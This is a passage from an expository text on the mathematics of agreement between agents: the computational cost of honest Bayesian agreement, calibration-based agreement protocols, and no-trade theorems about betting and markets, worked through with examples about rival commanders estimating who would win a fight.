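An inaccurate estimate makes the settlement more fragile. If the picks leak out after the rivals agree to an even draw but before they hold it, the side that would win the fight now values fighting at 80 and the draw at 50, so it will want to withdraw. If the estimate were already close to the pooled one, a leak would change it little. Rivals who share an estimate that may not be accurate should therefore hold the draw and hand over the prize quickly. This does not solve Powell's problem that the loser may refuse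 to give up the prize, since the loser of the draw would value a fight at 40 even without a leak.

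## How much computation honest agreement requires

Two agents with a common prior, Alice and Bob, can approximately agree after a number of messages that does not depend on how much they know, but each message may take an enormous amount of computation. To announce an estimate, Alice averages over every state consistent with what she has seen and with everything said so far. To find those states, she has to work out what Bob would have announced in each one, which depends on what he would have inferred from her earlier announcements.

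Suppose each side has 20 units, and each commander knows which of their own units have enough ammunition. Alice's first estimate is an average over the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible conditions of Bob's army. When Bob hears it, he must work out what she would have announced for each of the million possible conditions of her army. Each of those announcements is another average over a million cases, so he goes through about a trillion cases to interpret one number. He could store the results in a table and reuse it for later messages, but with 40 units a side the table would need more than 10²⁴ entries. Each commander could instead tell the other everything they know in 40 bits. Exchanging estimates saves much communication only when the agents know a great deal, and exact calculation is then infeasible.

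Agents could avoid the computation by ignoring their evidence. If both always announced 1/2, they would agree at once but learn nothing. So Aaronson requires agents with limited computing power to make a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians. He does not say exactly how much effort is necessary, but he proposes a test that he thinks is certainly sufficient, and a procedure that passes it.

### The referee's test

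Imagine a referee with unlimited computing power who knows the true state and reads the whole transcript. The referee has to decide whether Alice and Bob were perfect Bayesians or imitators, whom Aaronson calls "Bayesian wannabes", a term he takes from Hanson. The imitation succeeds if, for every yes-or-no test the referee might apply to the state and the transcript,

| P(yes, given imitators) − P(yes, given perfect Bayesians) | ≤ ζ,

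where ζ can be as small as one likes, such as 0.00001. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calls this a "Bayesian Turing Test", and Aaronson makes the same comparison. Turing argued that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking, and Aaronson thinks the same holds for Bayesian rationality.

Bob knows no more than the referee, so he cannot tell whether Alice is an imitator either, even if his own computing power is unlimited. If he learned that she was one and allowed for it, his announcements would hardly change. Alice and Bob therefore don't need to know how much computing power the other has. But the probabilities in the test are averages over the prior, so the imitation may still fail badly in a state that both agents considered very unlikely.

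### Two subroutines

The procedure assumes that each agent can already do two things:

- evaluate the quantity in question for any given state, such as deciding who would win if both armies were in a given condition;
- draw random samples from what either agent would consider possible, given that agent's initial information.

Aaronson argues that without these abilities the agents could hardly form an estimate before the conversation started. The debatable assumption is that Alice can sample from Bob's point of view as well as her own. He defends it by pointing out that she is already assumed to know Bob's partition, which describes what Bob would consider possible in each state, so there is no particular reason she could not sample from it. He adds that people do something similar when they try to guess what someone else is thinking.

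The procedure treats its two subroutines as black boxes, which may be slightly inaccurate, and measures computation by how often it calls them. The subroutines must be fast, because agents who know little enough to go through it all could simply disclose it. Aaronson suggests that time proportional to the logarithm of the number of bits an agent knows, with many processors working in parallel, better models a brain that goes straight to the relevant facts.

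Neither subroutine can sample from what an agent considers possible after hearing some messages. Nearly all of the cost comes from this gap.

### Knife edges and noise

Sampling gives Alice only an approximate estimate, and a small error can change the message she sends. In the two-bit protocol, if her exact estimate lies one millionth above the threshold for announcing "high", she needs hundreds of billions of samples to tell which side it is on. The gap could be exponentially small, in which case no practical number of samples would be enough. The referee would notice the difference, because a perfect Bayesian would always say "high" while an imitator would say "medium" about half the time.

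Aaronson's solution is to have everyone, including perfect Bayesians, add random noise to their announcements. Alice rounds her estimate to a fine grid and adds a random number between −w and w, where w is between ε/50 and ε/40. The noise has a triangular distribution, with probability highest at zero and falling linearly to nothing at −w and w. The noise is too small to prevent approximate agreement.

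For ε = 0.1, w can be 0.0025. If sampling puts Alice's estimate at 0.60001 instead of 0.6, the probabilities of her possible announcements barely change, so that announcement gives the referee an advantage of at most 0.00001 / 0.0025, or 0.4 percentage points.

The triangular shape also helps the listener. If Alice announces 0.602, Bob weights each possible condition of her army according to how likely that announcement would have been. The weight is 0.6 if her estimate would have been 0.601, 0.2 if it would have been 0.6, and zero if it would have been 0.59. Because the weight changes gradually, a small error in Bob's calculation of her estimate has a small effect. With noise spread evenly between −w and w, the weight would jump from full to zero at the edge, where a tiny error could make Bob wrongly rule out a possibility. Aaronson could not make evenly spread noise work. Bell-shaped noise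 would work, but it is harder to analyse.

### A tree of samples

Before the conversation starts, each agent builds a tree. Alice's tree works as follows.

1. She draws K samples of what Bob might have seen, given what she has seen.
2. For each sample, she draws K samples of what Bob would think she might have seen.
3. For each of those, she draws K samples of what she would then think Bob might have seen, and so on, with one level for each message in the conversation.

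Bob builds a similar tree from his side. Alice's first estimate is the average result over the K samples in the top level of her tree, and she announces it with noise. Each sample in Bob's top level is a version of Alice, and he averages the result over the K samples below it to find roughly what that version would have estimated. He weights the versions by how likely each was to make the announcement he heard, and his new estimate is the weighted average of the result. When he announces it, Alice does the same one level deeper, since she has to work out how each version of Bob would have interpreted her first message. Every further message uses another level.

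The method needs many samples because each announcement makes most of them useless. With w = 0.0025, if Alice's possible estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one version of her in 200 could have made a given announcement. Three announcements that each ruled out the same fraction would leave one version in 8 million. Unlikely announcements seldom occur, which reduces this problem, but a tree this large almost certainly has some branches where hardly any samples fit the conversation. The hardest part of the proof shows that accurate branches outweigh the inaccurate ones before their errors reach the top of the tree.

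### What the simulation costs

Let R be the number of messages. An error at one level of the tree grows by a factor that is itself exponential in R as it passes to the level above, and there are R levels. To control the error at the top, K has to grow exponentially in R². The tree has about Kᴿ samples, so the total cost is exponential in R³. Since the noisy protocol takes at most 2/(δε²) messages, this gives the factor 1/(δ³ε⁶) in Aaronson's bound on the number of calls, which is of order

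exp( 8 ln(550/ε) / (δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ) / (δε²) ).

The bound does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is extremely large. Aaronson calculates that it exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls, a number with more than 11,000 digits, when ε and δ are both 1/2. The conversation in this case has at most 16 messages, and afterward the estimates may still differ by more than 0.5 half the time. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound is about 2 to the power of 100 billion.

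Aaronson replies that the computation required doesn't grow with the agents' knowledge, and that the first efficient algorithm for a problem is often impractical until someone improves it. He conjectures that the factor 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could come down to 1/(δ²ε⁴), or even to 1/(δε²). He also argues that his agents need so much computation only because they cannot sample from the possibilities consistent with the messages. Real agents can probably do this to some extent, since they can sample when the conversation begins and have presumably had other conversations.

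For an event, the fourfold reduction in the message bound also applies here and makes the exponent 64 times smaller. At ε = δ = 1/2, the exponent falls from 36,864 to 576, but 2⁵⁷⁶ still has 174 digits.

Nayebi later extended the simulation to many agents, many questions and agents without a common prior, but it remains impractical. For two agents with a common prior, one question, and ε, δ and ζ all equal to 1/2, the general formula gives about 10 to the power of 10^13.28 calls. This is far more than Aaronson's figure, mainly because the formula allows for 18,432 messages where Aaronson's allows for 16. The number of calls is still exponential in the cube of the number of messages. Nayebi also proved that any method based on such trees sometimes needs a huge number of samples, but the proof concerns agents whose priors differ only in some rare state, which the samples have to find. It therefore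 doesn't answer Aaronson's question of whether agents who share a prior could use a simulation that takes far less computation.

The other, stronger reply is that Alice would not need a tree if she could sample directly from what she considers possible after the latest message. At ε = δ = 1/2, the referee's advantage would stay below 1% if each of the 16 announcements were off by about 0.000006 on average. That accuracy takes about 6 billion samples per announcement, or 100 billion in all, which is feasible for a computer if each sample takes little computation. So whether honest agreement is practical depends mostly on how hard it is to account for what others have said.

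### When other people's opinions are hard to interpret

Taking account of what others have said can be extremely hard when there are many agents. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies a network of honest Bayesians who want to know which of two states is true, such as whether Alice's side would win. Both states are equally likely at first. Each agent receives at most one piece of evidence, which favours one state or the other, and the pieces are independent given the truth. In every round, all the agents simultaneously tell their neighbours which state they think more likely, without giving a probability. The network and the reliability of everyone's evidence are common knowledge.

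The first two rounds take little computation. In the first, each agent announces whatever its own evidence suggests. In the second, it adds up its own evidence and its neighbours', weighting each piece by the logarithm of how many times likelier it is in one state than in the other. A report that is right 80% of the time counts for ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and one that is right 60% of the time counts for ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so an agent with an 80% report in favour of Alice's side overrules three neighbours with 60% reports against it. From the third round on, an agent can't just add up what it hears, since two neighbours may say the same thing because they both listened to a third agent. It has to work out which combinations of everyone's hidden evidence could have produced all the announcements so far.

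Hązła and colleagues proved that working out an agent's next announcement is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game where two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no PSPACE-hard problem can be solved efficiently.

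The proof builds a network in which estimating an observer's belief solves a logic puzzle. Some agents' private evidence represents the variables of a formula, and the observer learns from other agents' announcements only that this evidence obeys certain rules. The proof sets the reliabilities of the evidence so that even one solution to the formula outweighs all the combinations that are not solutions. The observer should then be nearly certain of one state if a solution exists and of the other if none does, so even a rough estimate would solve the puzzle. The third round is enough for puzzles of this kind, which are NP-hard, and more rounds allow harder puzzles in which players take turns.

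Much less is known about Alice and Bob, who exchange probabilities and have no network around them:

- The number of agents in the proof grows with the size of the puzzle, so it gives no hardness result for two agents.
- If agents announce exact probabilities, Hązła and colleagues prove only that computing them exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. With 30 variables, one extra solution changes the observer's odds by about one in a billion, so the proof does not rule out a good approximation.
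- They conjecture that the problem is PSPACE-hard if agents round their probabilities to a fixed number of digits.
- In a variant where the evidence follows a bell curve and agents announce their beliefs, the computation is efficient.

The hard cases also specify exactly what the observer has heard, and the prior probability of hearing it shrinks exponentially as the puzzle grows. Aaronson's guarantee holds on average over the prior, so an imitator could pass the referee's test while failing in every hard case.

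Hązła and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the computation might help explain why honest people disagree. Aaronson concludes nearly the opposite, that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. His result shows, surprisingly, that knowing more does not by itself make agreement harder. But at 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls, it is weak evidence that any real pair of agents could reach agreement this way.

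Bedaywi and colleagues assume that two agents, Alice and Bob, know the reward for each action in each state and want to help choose a good action. Their method sorts each agent's possible observations into a limited number of groups, so that replacing the exact rewards with group averages makes almost no difference to any short conversation. The agents then tell each other only about their groups. If some short protocol leads to good decisions, this method finds one that does nearly as well, in time polynomial in the number of possible observations. That is practical for a million possible observations, but not for observations of 1,000 bits, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the agents insist on perfect decisions, then unless P = NP, every efficient method uses exponentially more bits than the shortest protocol in some cases. Other protocols, such as those in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*,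 do not need exact Bayesian estimates.

### Disagreements about a calculation

Agents who cannot do all this computation may go on disagreeing, but private information would not explain their disagreement. Hanson's thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, contains an early version of his argument about Bayesian wannabes. Its agents can make any mistakes, and these can differ from state to state. Earlier models of limited reasoning had either assumed a particular method of calculation or given agents nearly as much power as a perfect Bayesian. In some, agents knew everything a computer could work out in finite time. Hanson's agents only have to be "savvy", meaning that they understand some easily computed consequences of making mistakes.

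Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts her side's chance of winning at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.5. Let P be the set of possibilities they have not publicly ruled out, and let z be the exact probability that Alice's side wins given P. If both conditioned perfectly, each one's estimates would average z over P, as in the proof of Aumann's theorem. Alice's average error over P is therefore 0.8 − z and Bob's is 0.5 − z. These differ by 0.3 whatever z is, so at least one of them is wrong on average. If each trusts their own method, Alice thinks z is 0.8 and Bob's estimates are 0.3 too low on average, while Bob thinks z is 0.5 and Alice's estimates are 0.3 too high.

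But z depends only on the common prior and P, neither of which involves private information, so a secret report about the strength of a fortress can't change it. Hanson compares this to two agents who know each other's methods and always arrive at different values for π. To settle the matter, Alice and Bob need a better calculation. They could look for the mistake by trying both methods on invented battles, without revealing secrets.

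The argument depends on a common prior, since with different priors Alice and Bob could both calculate correctly and still get different values of z. Hanson concludes that lasting disagreements seem to be about computation or priors.

### Modelling an agent as large as oneself

Even sampling what Bob might know may be too hard for Alice, because what he knows includes things about her. Aaronson describes the problem as a series of levels. The first consists of the possible states of the world outside the two agents, the second of what they might know about the first, the third of what they might know about the second, and so on. A full description of a state would have to cover every level, so there would be infinitely many states, but the theorems assume finitely many.

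Aaronson answers that a finite brain can hold only finitely many of these combinations. This again raises the puzzle of how a brain could have room to reason about every state of itself and of another brain just as large. He relates the puzzle to the arguments Gödel and Turing used to find limits on what formal systems and computers can establish.

Aaronson thinks his simulation makes the puzzle less serious, though it does not remove it. Alice draws samples, so she never has to list everything Bob might know. The tree has only one level for each message, so a conversation of 16 messages needs only 16 levels of what she thinks he thinks. She also does not have to store the whole tree if she can work through one branch at a time and regenerate samples when she needs them again.

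Each sample on the branch is still a complete description of what one agent might know about the topic. If each description takes up 1% of Alice's memory, a branch of 16 samples takes up 16%. At ε = δ = 0.1, the conversation may run to 2,000 messages, and a branch of 2,000 samples would need 20 times as much memory as she has. The branch would fit only if her knowledge of the topic took up less than 0.05% of her memory.

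## Agreement protocols that replace exact Bayesian reasoning with calibration

The proven method for imitating two perfect Bayesians takes far too much computation and still requires a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* removes the need for both a common prior and exact conditioning. Alice and Bob may form their estimates however they like, as long as the estimates are calibrated, meaning roughly that events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

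Calibration is a property of a long record, so these theorems concern many conversations, each about a different event. Suppose the two sides skirmish on their border every day. Each morning Alice and Bob see different evidence and take turns announcing the probability that Alice's side will win, until an announcement comes within ε of the one before it. The skirmish then takes place, and both see who won. The theorems hold however the days are related, even if an adversary chooses each day's evidence and result.

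### The calibration condition

Bob's announcements satisfy conversation calibration if the following holds for every round k in which he speaks and every pair of numbers v′ and v. Take all the days on which the conversation reached round k, Alice had just announced v′ and Bob replied v. Over those days,

sum of (v − y) = 0,

where y is 1 if Alice's side won and 0 if it lost. In other words, her side won exactly a fraction v of those skirmishes. Alice's condition is the same with the roles reversed.

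The condition depends only on the last two numbers in the conversation. Bob's forecasts can satisfy it even if they are too high on rainy days, or on days when Alice opened with 0.9, as long as errors in the other direction cancel these among days with the same last two numbers. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets a much stronger standard. Her estimate is unbiased given everything she has seen and heard, so over many days she comes arbitrarily close to satisfying the condition. A forecaster may also satisfy it without having a prior, while a Bayesian with a false prior may fail it.

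Few days share exactly the same pair of numbers, so the theorems group the other agent's announcements into narrow bands and measure an agent's error by its distance to calibration, the smallest total change that would make its forecasts perfectly calibrated.

### Why calibration is enough

In his proof, Aaronson tracked the average square of the estimates under the common prior. Without a prior, one can instead track the average squared error of the estimates against the actual outcomes.

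If Alice opens with a 0.7 probability that her side will win the day's skirmish on each of 1,000 days, Bob might reply 0.9 on 500 of those days and 0.5 on the other 500. If he is calibrated, Alice's side wins 450 skirmishes in the first group and 250 in the second. Over all 1,000 days, the average squared error is 0.21 for Alice's 0.7 and 0.17 for Bob's replies. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between their numbers.

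This happens with any numbers. On the days when Bob answers v′ with v, the true frequency is v, so replacing v′ with v lowers the average squared error by exactly (v − v′)². If the conversation continues after his message, v and v′ differed by at least ε. So while more than a fraction δ of the conversations are still going, each message lowers the average squared error over all days by more than δε². That error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so after 1/(δε²) messages at most a fraction δ of the conversations can still be going, which is Aaronson's bound again. The same argument shows that the final estimates are on average more accurate than either agent's first ones.

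### Making any forecaster calibrated

Alice can start from any forecaster, such as a neural network or an experienced officer, and she opens each conversation with its forecast unchanged. For each later round, she keeps a separate small program for each band that Bob's last number might fall in. If she opens with 0.7 and Bob replies with 0.9, she uses the round 3 program for numbers near 0.9, which has recorded only the results of earlier days when Bob's reply was also near 0.9. Her side won 90% of the skirmishes on those days, so the program outputs about 0.9, and the two agree after three messages.

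Each program chooses its forecasts from a grid of values between 0 and 1 and follows a simple rule.

1. For each grid value p, it keeps a tally of p − y over the days it has credited to p. A positive tally means that p has been too high.
2. It finds two neighbouring values where the lower one's tally is zero or negative and the upper one's is zero or positive, and outputs either of them. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can never have been too high and a forecast of 1 can never have been too low.
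3. After the skirmish, it credits the day to the upper value if Alice's side won and to the lower value if it lost.

A win lowers a tally that was zero or above, and a loss raises one that was zero or below, so every tally stays within 1 of zero. Over T days, with grid values 1/√T apart, the tallies add at most √T + 1 to the distance to calibration. The difference between the output and credited values adds at most √T more. The total is therefore at most 2√T + 1, whatever the results. For 10,000 forecasts that is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast.

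The rule takes very little computation, but after the opening round it uses only Bob's last number and past results, not Alice's evidence. Alice in effect repeats Bob's number with its usual bias removed. This is enough to reach agreement, but much of what she knows may go unused.

### How fast the agents agree

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* proves that, with a long enough record, the parties agree on a fraction 1 − δ of the days within the following numbers of messages.

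| What the agents announce | Messages, at most | For ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 2/(δε²) | 2,000 |
| Estimates of d quantities | 2d/(δε²) | 10,000 if d = 5 |
| One estimate, with n agents | 2n/(δε²) | 10,000 if n = 5 |
| Only a preferred action | 1/(δε) + 1 | 101 |

When two agents estimate d quantities, they agree if their estimates of each quantity are within ε of each other, and the estimates must be calibrated for each quantity separately. The bound grows with d because the total squared error can be as large as d. With n agents, it is enough for one agent to be calibrated towards each of the others and for each of them to be calibrated towards that agent.

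Agents who announce actions must share a utility function, which gives the value of each action for each outcome. For each pair of actions, both agents' private forecasts must be right on average over the days when Alice has just proposed one and Bob the other. They agree when each thinks the other's action has utility within ε of the best. Every message that leaves them disagreeing on at least a fraction δ of the days raises their average utility by more than δε, so the bound on the number of messages depends on 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

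The faster rate does not bring estimates together any faster. Suppose Alice and Bob choose odds q for a lottery settlement and score them by 1 − (q − y)². Odds that are off by 0.1 lower utility by only 0.01, so they need ε = 0.01 to come within 0.1 of each other. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,000 messages, the same as the 1/(δε²) bound for estimates within 0.1. Announcing actions helps most when a decision depends on many unknown quantities.

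### Many skirmishes or one war

For single estimates, the proof needs a record of about (24/(δε²))³ conversations. That is 3.6 billion when ε and δ are both 0.25, and 14 trillion when both are 0.1, or about 440,000 years at one conversation a second. These figures are for the worst sequence of results an adversary could devise, and ordinary sequences may need far fewer conversations.

The fraction δ now refers to days that actually happened, which is an improvement on Aaronson's theorem, where δ is a probability under a prior that may be false. But the new guarantee weights every day equally, and the days without agreement may include one when a skirmish could become a war. Calibration also gives little protection against rare bluffs. If Bob misstates his estimate on one day in a thousand, his distance to calibration rises by at most 0.001 per forecast, and he can choose to bluff on the most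 important day.

The calibration condition is useless for a single war. Exact calibration over one event would require a forecast of 0 or 1 that turned out to be right, so both agents would have to know the winner in advance. Approximate calibration permits any forecast, because it allows an error of 2√T + 1, which is 3 when T is 1, and a single forecast cannot be off by more than 1. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* proves a version of its result for one conversation by treating it as the first in an endless series of days drawn independently from a prior, since the first day is no different from the rest. However, this works only if both agents are exact Bayesians who know that prior, which brings back the assumptions that calibration was meant to replace.

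Avoiding a war creates another problem, because nobody finds out who would have won. Suppose Alice and Bob draw lots whenever they agree and fight only when they don't. Their programs then learn only from days of disagreement. If both open with 0.5 on misty days, when Alice's side would in fact win 90% of the time, they will agree at once, draw lots at even odds and never discover the mistake. Results from clear days do not help, since the odds on those days need not be related to the odds on misty days. The rivals could let a few skirmishes go ahead at random to observe the outcomes, but no one would fight a war for that purpose. They could also practise on simulated battles, but the guarantee would then cover only the simulations.

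### Combining what the agents know

Calibration does not ensure that the agents use all their evidence. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) strengthen the condition so that the agents use more of it. Each agent has a class of formulas that turn its own evidence into a forecast, such as all linear formulas with weights up to some limit. The new condition requires that, on the days when Alice had just announced v′ and Bob replied v, no formula in Bob's class would have had a lower squared error than his v. If the class includes constant forecasts, this implies conversation calibration.

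The goal is to make the final estimates as accurate as the best formula in a joint class, whose formulas use both agents' evidence. This requires the classes to satisfy a weak learning condition: whenever some joint formula beats the best constant forecast, some formula that uses only Alice's evidence or only Bob's must also beat that forecast, even if only slightly.

In rough outline, the proof uses the fact that as the agents approach agreement, the forecasts in some round nearly satisfy both agents' conditions. If a joint formula were more accurate than those forecasts, then for some v it would beat always predicting v on the days when the forecast was v. By weak learning, Alice or Bob could also beat v on those days using only their own evidence, but their conditions rule this out. The average shortfall against the best joint formula therefore tends to zero as the number of days grows,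 provided that the agents also gradually allow longer conversations.

Linear formulas satisfy weak learning because if the sum of a part that depends on Alice's evidence and a part that depends on Bob's is positively correlated with the result, at least one of the parts must be too. In the fight over the valley, neither commander's choice of road is correlated with the result by itself, so no linear formula beats a constant 0.5. The agents therefore meet the guarantee by both saying 0.5.

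The theorem also applies to exact Bayesians with a common prior. Once they agree, they are about as accurate as the best linear formula in their combined evidence, whatever the prior. The earlier guarantee required rectangle substitutes. Collina and colleagues prove that weak learning is a strictly weaker requirement and that it cannot be weakened further for this kind of argument.

Even with linear formulas, combining the opening estimates is sometimes not enough, and the agents must respond to each other. Suppose Bob has an engineer's report on a fortress wall, and Alice has no report but knows how much this engineer has exaggerated. She can't learn anything about the wall from that alone, so she always opens with the same number. No way of averaging the two opening estimates can remove the exaggeration, because her number is the same however large it is. But once she hears Bob's estimate,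 she can correct it. Collina and colleagues prove that in some cases no function of the two opening estimates comes close to the best linear formula.

They also give a simpler version in which the agents learn from past cases and then discuss new ones without seeing the results. This version would suit a war that never happens, if one had many past wars drawn from the same distribution as the new one. For two particular rivals, it is hard to say what that distribution would be.

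### Agents who plan what to tell each other

Bedaywi and colleagues look for the best short conversation of any kind, not just exchanges of estimates. They return to assuming a known prior, and everyone knows and shares the same rewards. Alice and Bob send messages, and Charlie, who hears only the messages, chooses the action.

The regularity-based coarsening method builds its groups of observations step by step, starting with one group for each agent and a table of the average reward of each action.

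1. It searches for an action, a set S of Alice's observations and a set T of Bob's such that the table badly misstates the reward of that action when her observation is in S and his is in T.
2. It splits the groups along S and T and recomputes the averages.
3. It stops when no such misstatement exceeds ε.

Each split raises the average square of the entries in the table by at least a fixed multiple of ε². That average cannot exceed 1, so the number of splits is at most of order 1/ε². Aaronson bounds the length of his conversations in much the same way. Alice then uses one bit per split to tell Charlie whether her observation is in S, and Bob does the same for T.

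The table contains true averages, so Charlie's plan earns exactly the average reward calculated from the table. Any short conversation sorts the pairs of observations into N rectangles, with one action for each. The table's error on each rectangle is at most ε, so the plan does at most Nε worse than the best such conversation. A conversation of k bits produces at most 2ᵏ rectangles, so the number of bits the method needs depends on the length of the shortest good conversation, not on the number of possible observations.

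The bound has large constants. With two actions, four rectangles and a permitted loss of 0.1, it is about 1.8 million bits from each agent, while an agent could identify which of a million possible observations it made with 20 bits. The method may stop after far fewer splits than the bound allows, but the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the amount of communication grows.

Bedaywi and colleagues also examine what happens when Alice and Bob keep announcing the action each prefers. One of their examples is a larger version of the fight over the valley. Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 0 to 99, and Charlie has to name the last two digits of the sum. A correct "00" earns 1, and any other correct answer earns slightly less. To each agent, all hundred answers are equally likely, so both prefer "00" from the start and never change their minds. They are right 1% of the time, although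 they could always be right if each sent seven bits. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that agents who have settled on an action can't do much worse than this. If N rectangles are enough to earn a reward of α, and no reward is negative, agents who agree and will never change their minds earn at least α/√N on average.

The exchange can also take far too long. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a number from 1 to 1,000, and the numbers are either equal or one apart. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal one, and Charlie has to say whether the numbers are the same. An agent with any number from 2 to 999 gives "same" a probability of 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, and so prefers "different". An agent with 1 or 1,000 gives it 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and prefers "same".

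If both hold 300, both say "different" in the first round, which rules out 1 and 1,000. The next round rules out 2 and 999, and so on. Both wrongly say "different" 299 times before they say "same". Agents who stopped at their first agreement, as in the action protocol of *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, would be right only about 57% of the time. If each instead said whether their number was odd or even, Charlie would always be right after two bits.

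Weak learning rules out such cases, and Bedaywi and colleagues show that it also implies that a short, nearly optimal conversation exists. Their own method assumes only that such a conversation exists, not weak learning, so it covers more situations. However, it needs the prior and the full table of rewards, which the calibrated protocols do not. It also needs Alice and Bob to want the same thing. They leave to future work agents whose goals partly conflict, such as rivals who both gain from avoiding a fight but for whom better odds for one mean worse odds for the other.

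## Why agents with a common prior refuse to bet against each other

Calibrated agents can agree without sharing a prior, but a shared prior, unlike calibration, also stops agents from betting on their disagreements. Suppose Alice gives her side a 0.7 chance of winning tomorrow's skirmish and Bob gives it 0.5. Alice could pay Bob 0.6 for a promise of 1 if her side wins, and each would expect to gain 0.1. But if they have a common prior, they cannot both go through with the bet once it is common knowledge that both are willing.

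Results of this kind are called no-trade theorems. Milgrom and Stokey proved one for markets in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Geanakoplos and Sebenius dealt with a bet between two people in *Don't Bet on It* (1982; journal version 1983).

### The argument for two people

A bet specifies how much Bob pays Alice in each state, with a negative amount meaning that she pays him. Suppose it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, and let P be the merged cell that contains the true state.

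1. Alice expects to gain in every one of her cells in P.
2. P consists of whole cells of hers, so the average payment over P, weighted by the common prior, is positive.
3. Bob also expects to gain in every one of his cells in P, and these fill P too, so the average payment over P is negative.
4. One average cannot be both positive and negative, so the supposition is false.

The argument against betting requires less than Aumann's theorem, because only which side of the odds each estimate is on must be common knowledge, not the estimates themselves. Bonanno and Nehring point out that it can be common knowledge that two agents disagree, as long as it is not common knowledge whose estimate is higher. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and Bob knows which while Alice does not. It is common knowledge that her estimate is 2 and that his is different. They still won't bet, because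 Alice would have to choose a side without knowing which one Bob would want.

### A bet that falls apart

Milgrom and Stokey give an example with five situations, restated here as a bet on the skirmish. The loser pays the winner 1, so Alice wants the bet if her estimate is above 0.5, and Bob wants it if his is below 0.5.

| Situation | Prior probability that Alice's side wins | Prior probability that it loses | Alice's cell | Alice's estimate | Bob's cell | Bob's estimate |
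|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | 0.56 | {1} | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | 0.56 | {2, 3} | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 0.67 | {2, 3} | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 0.67 | {4, 5} | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | 0.20 | {4, 5} | 0.44 |

The true situation is 3, and both want the bet. Each also knows that the other wants it, since Bob would accept in 3 or 4 and Alice would accept in 2 or 3. Now suppose they take turns saying whether they still accept.

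1. Alice accepts. She would have refused in situation 5, so everyone can rule it out.
2. Bob accepts. In situation 1 he would have refused from the start. In situation 4 he would have refused now, because with 5 gone he would know that Alice's side had a 0.75 chance. His acceptance rules out both.
3. Alice now knows that the situation is 3, where her chances are even. The bet offers her no expected gain, and if she dislikes risk at all, she withdraws.

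Bob would still like to bet. He can't tell 2 from 3, and a cautious Alice would have withdrawn in either case, so his estimate stays at 0.33 while hers is 0.5. Discussing a bet can therefore prevent it without bringing the estimates together. Geanakoplos and Sebenius proved that if two people share a prior and know each other's partitions, discussing whether a bet is acceptable always reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

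If Alice and Bob ignore what acceptance reveals, they bet in situations 2, 3 and 4. Alice gains a third of the stake on average in situations 3 and 4, which have a combined prior probability of 0.3. She loses half the stake on average in situation 2, which has a prior probability of 0.2. Her gains and losses therefore cancel on average, although she expects a profit every time she bets. Her mistake is in the cell {1, 2}, where she puts her chance of winning at 0.56. Within that cell, Bob takes the bet only in situation 2, where her chance is 0.25.

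*Rationalizable Trade* gives a simple example. Two players each receive an envelope of money and may swap if both agree. A player with 10 dollars, the most an envelope can hold, refuses. A player with 9 then knows that anyone willing to swap has 9 or less, and refuses too. The same reasoning applies to a player with 8, then 7, and so on.

### Traders in a market

Milgrom and Stokey begin with traders who have already traded until no further exchange could help one without hurting another. Economists call this allocation Pareto-optimal. Each trader then receives private information, such as a report on the grain harvest. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, then everyone is indifferent to it. If all the traders strictly dislike risk, no trade takes place.

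The proof uses a hypothetical contract, signed before the reports arrived, to make this trade if the merged cell turns out to be P and otherwise do nothing. Everyone is willing to trade at every state in P, so averaging over their cells shows that everyone would have accepted the contract. Anyone who strictly gains from the trade now would also have strictly gained from the contract then. The payments may depend on the reports as well as the harvest, but replacing them with their average for each size of harvest gives risk-averse traders a contract they like at least as much. The starting position could therefore have been improved, which contradicts the assumption.

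For the averaged payments to balance, the traders must agree on how likely each report is for a given harvest, but they can disagree on how likely each harvest is. If Alice's odds on a poor harvest are 2 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 1, a report that is twice as likely before a poor harvest as before a good one moves them to 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. If the relative price of a contract on a poor harvest also doubles, neither has a reason to change what they hold.

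So prices can move without anyone trading. Milgrom and Stokey found this disturbing, because it leaves unclear why traders would pay for information, or how prices could come to reflect information if the people who have it do not trade. Their colleague Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who would not join a club that would have him as a member.

### What happens without each premise

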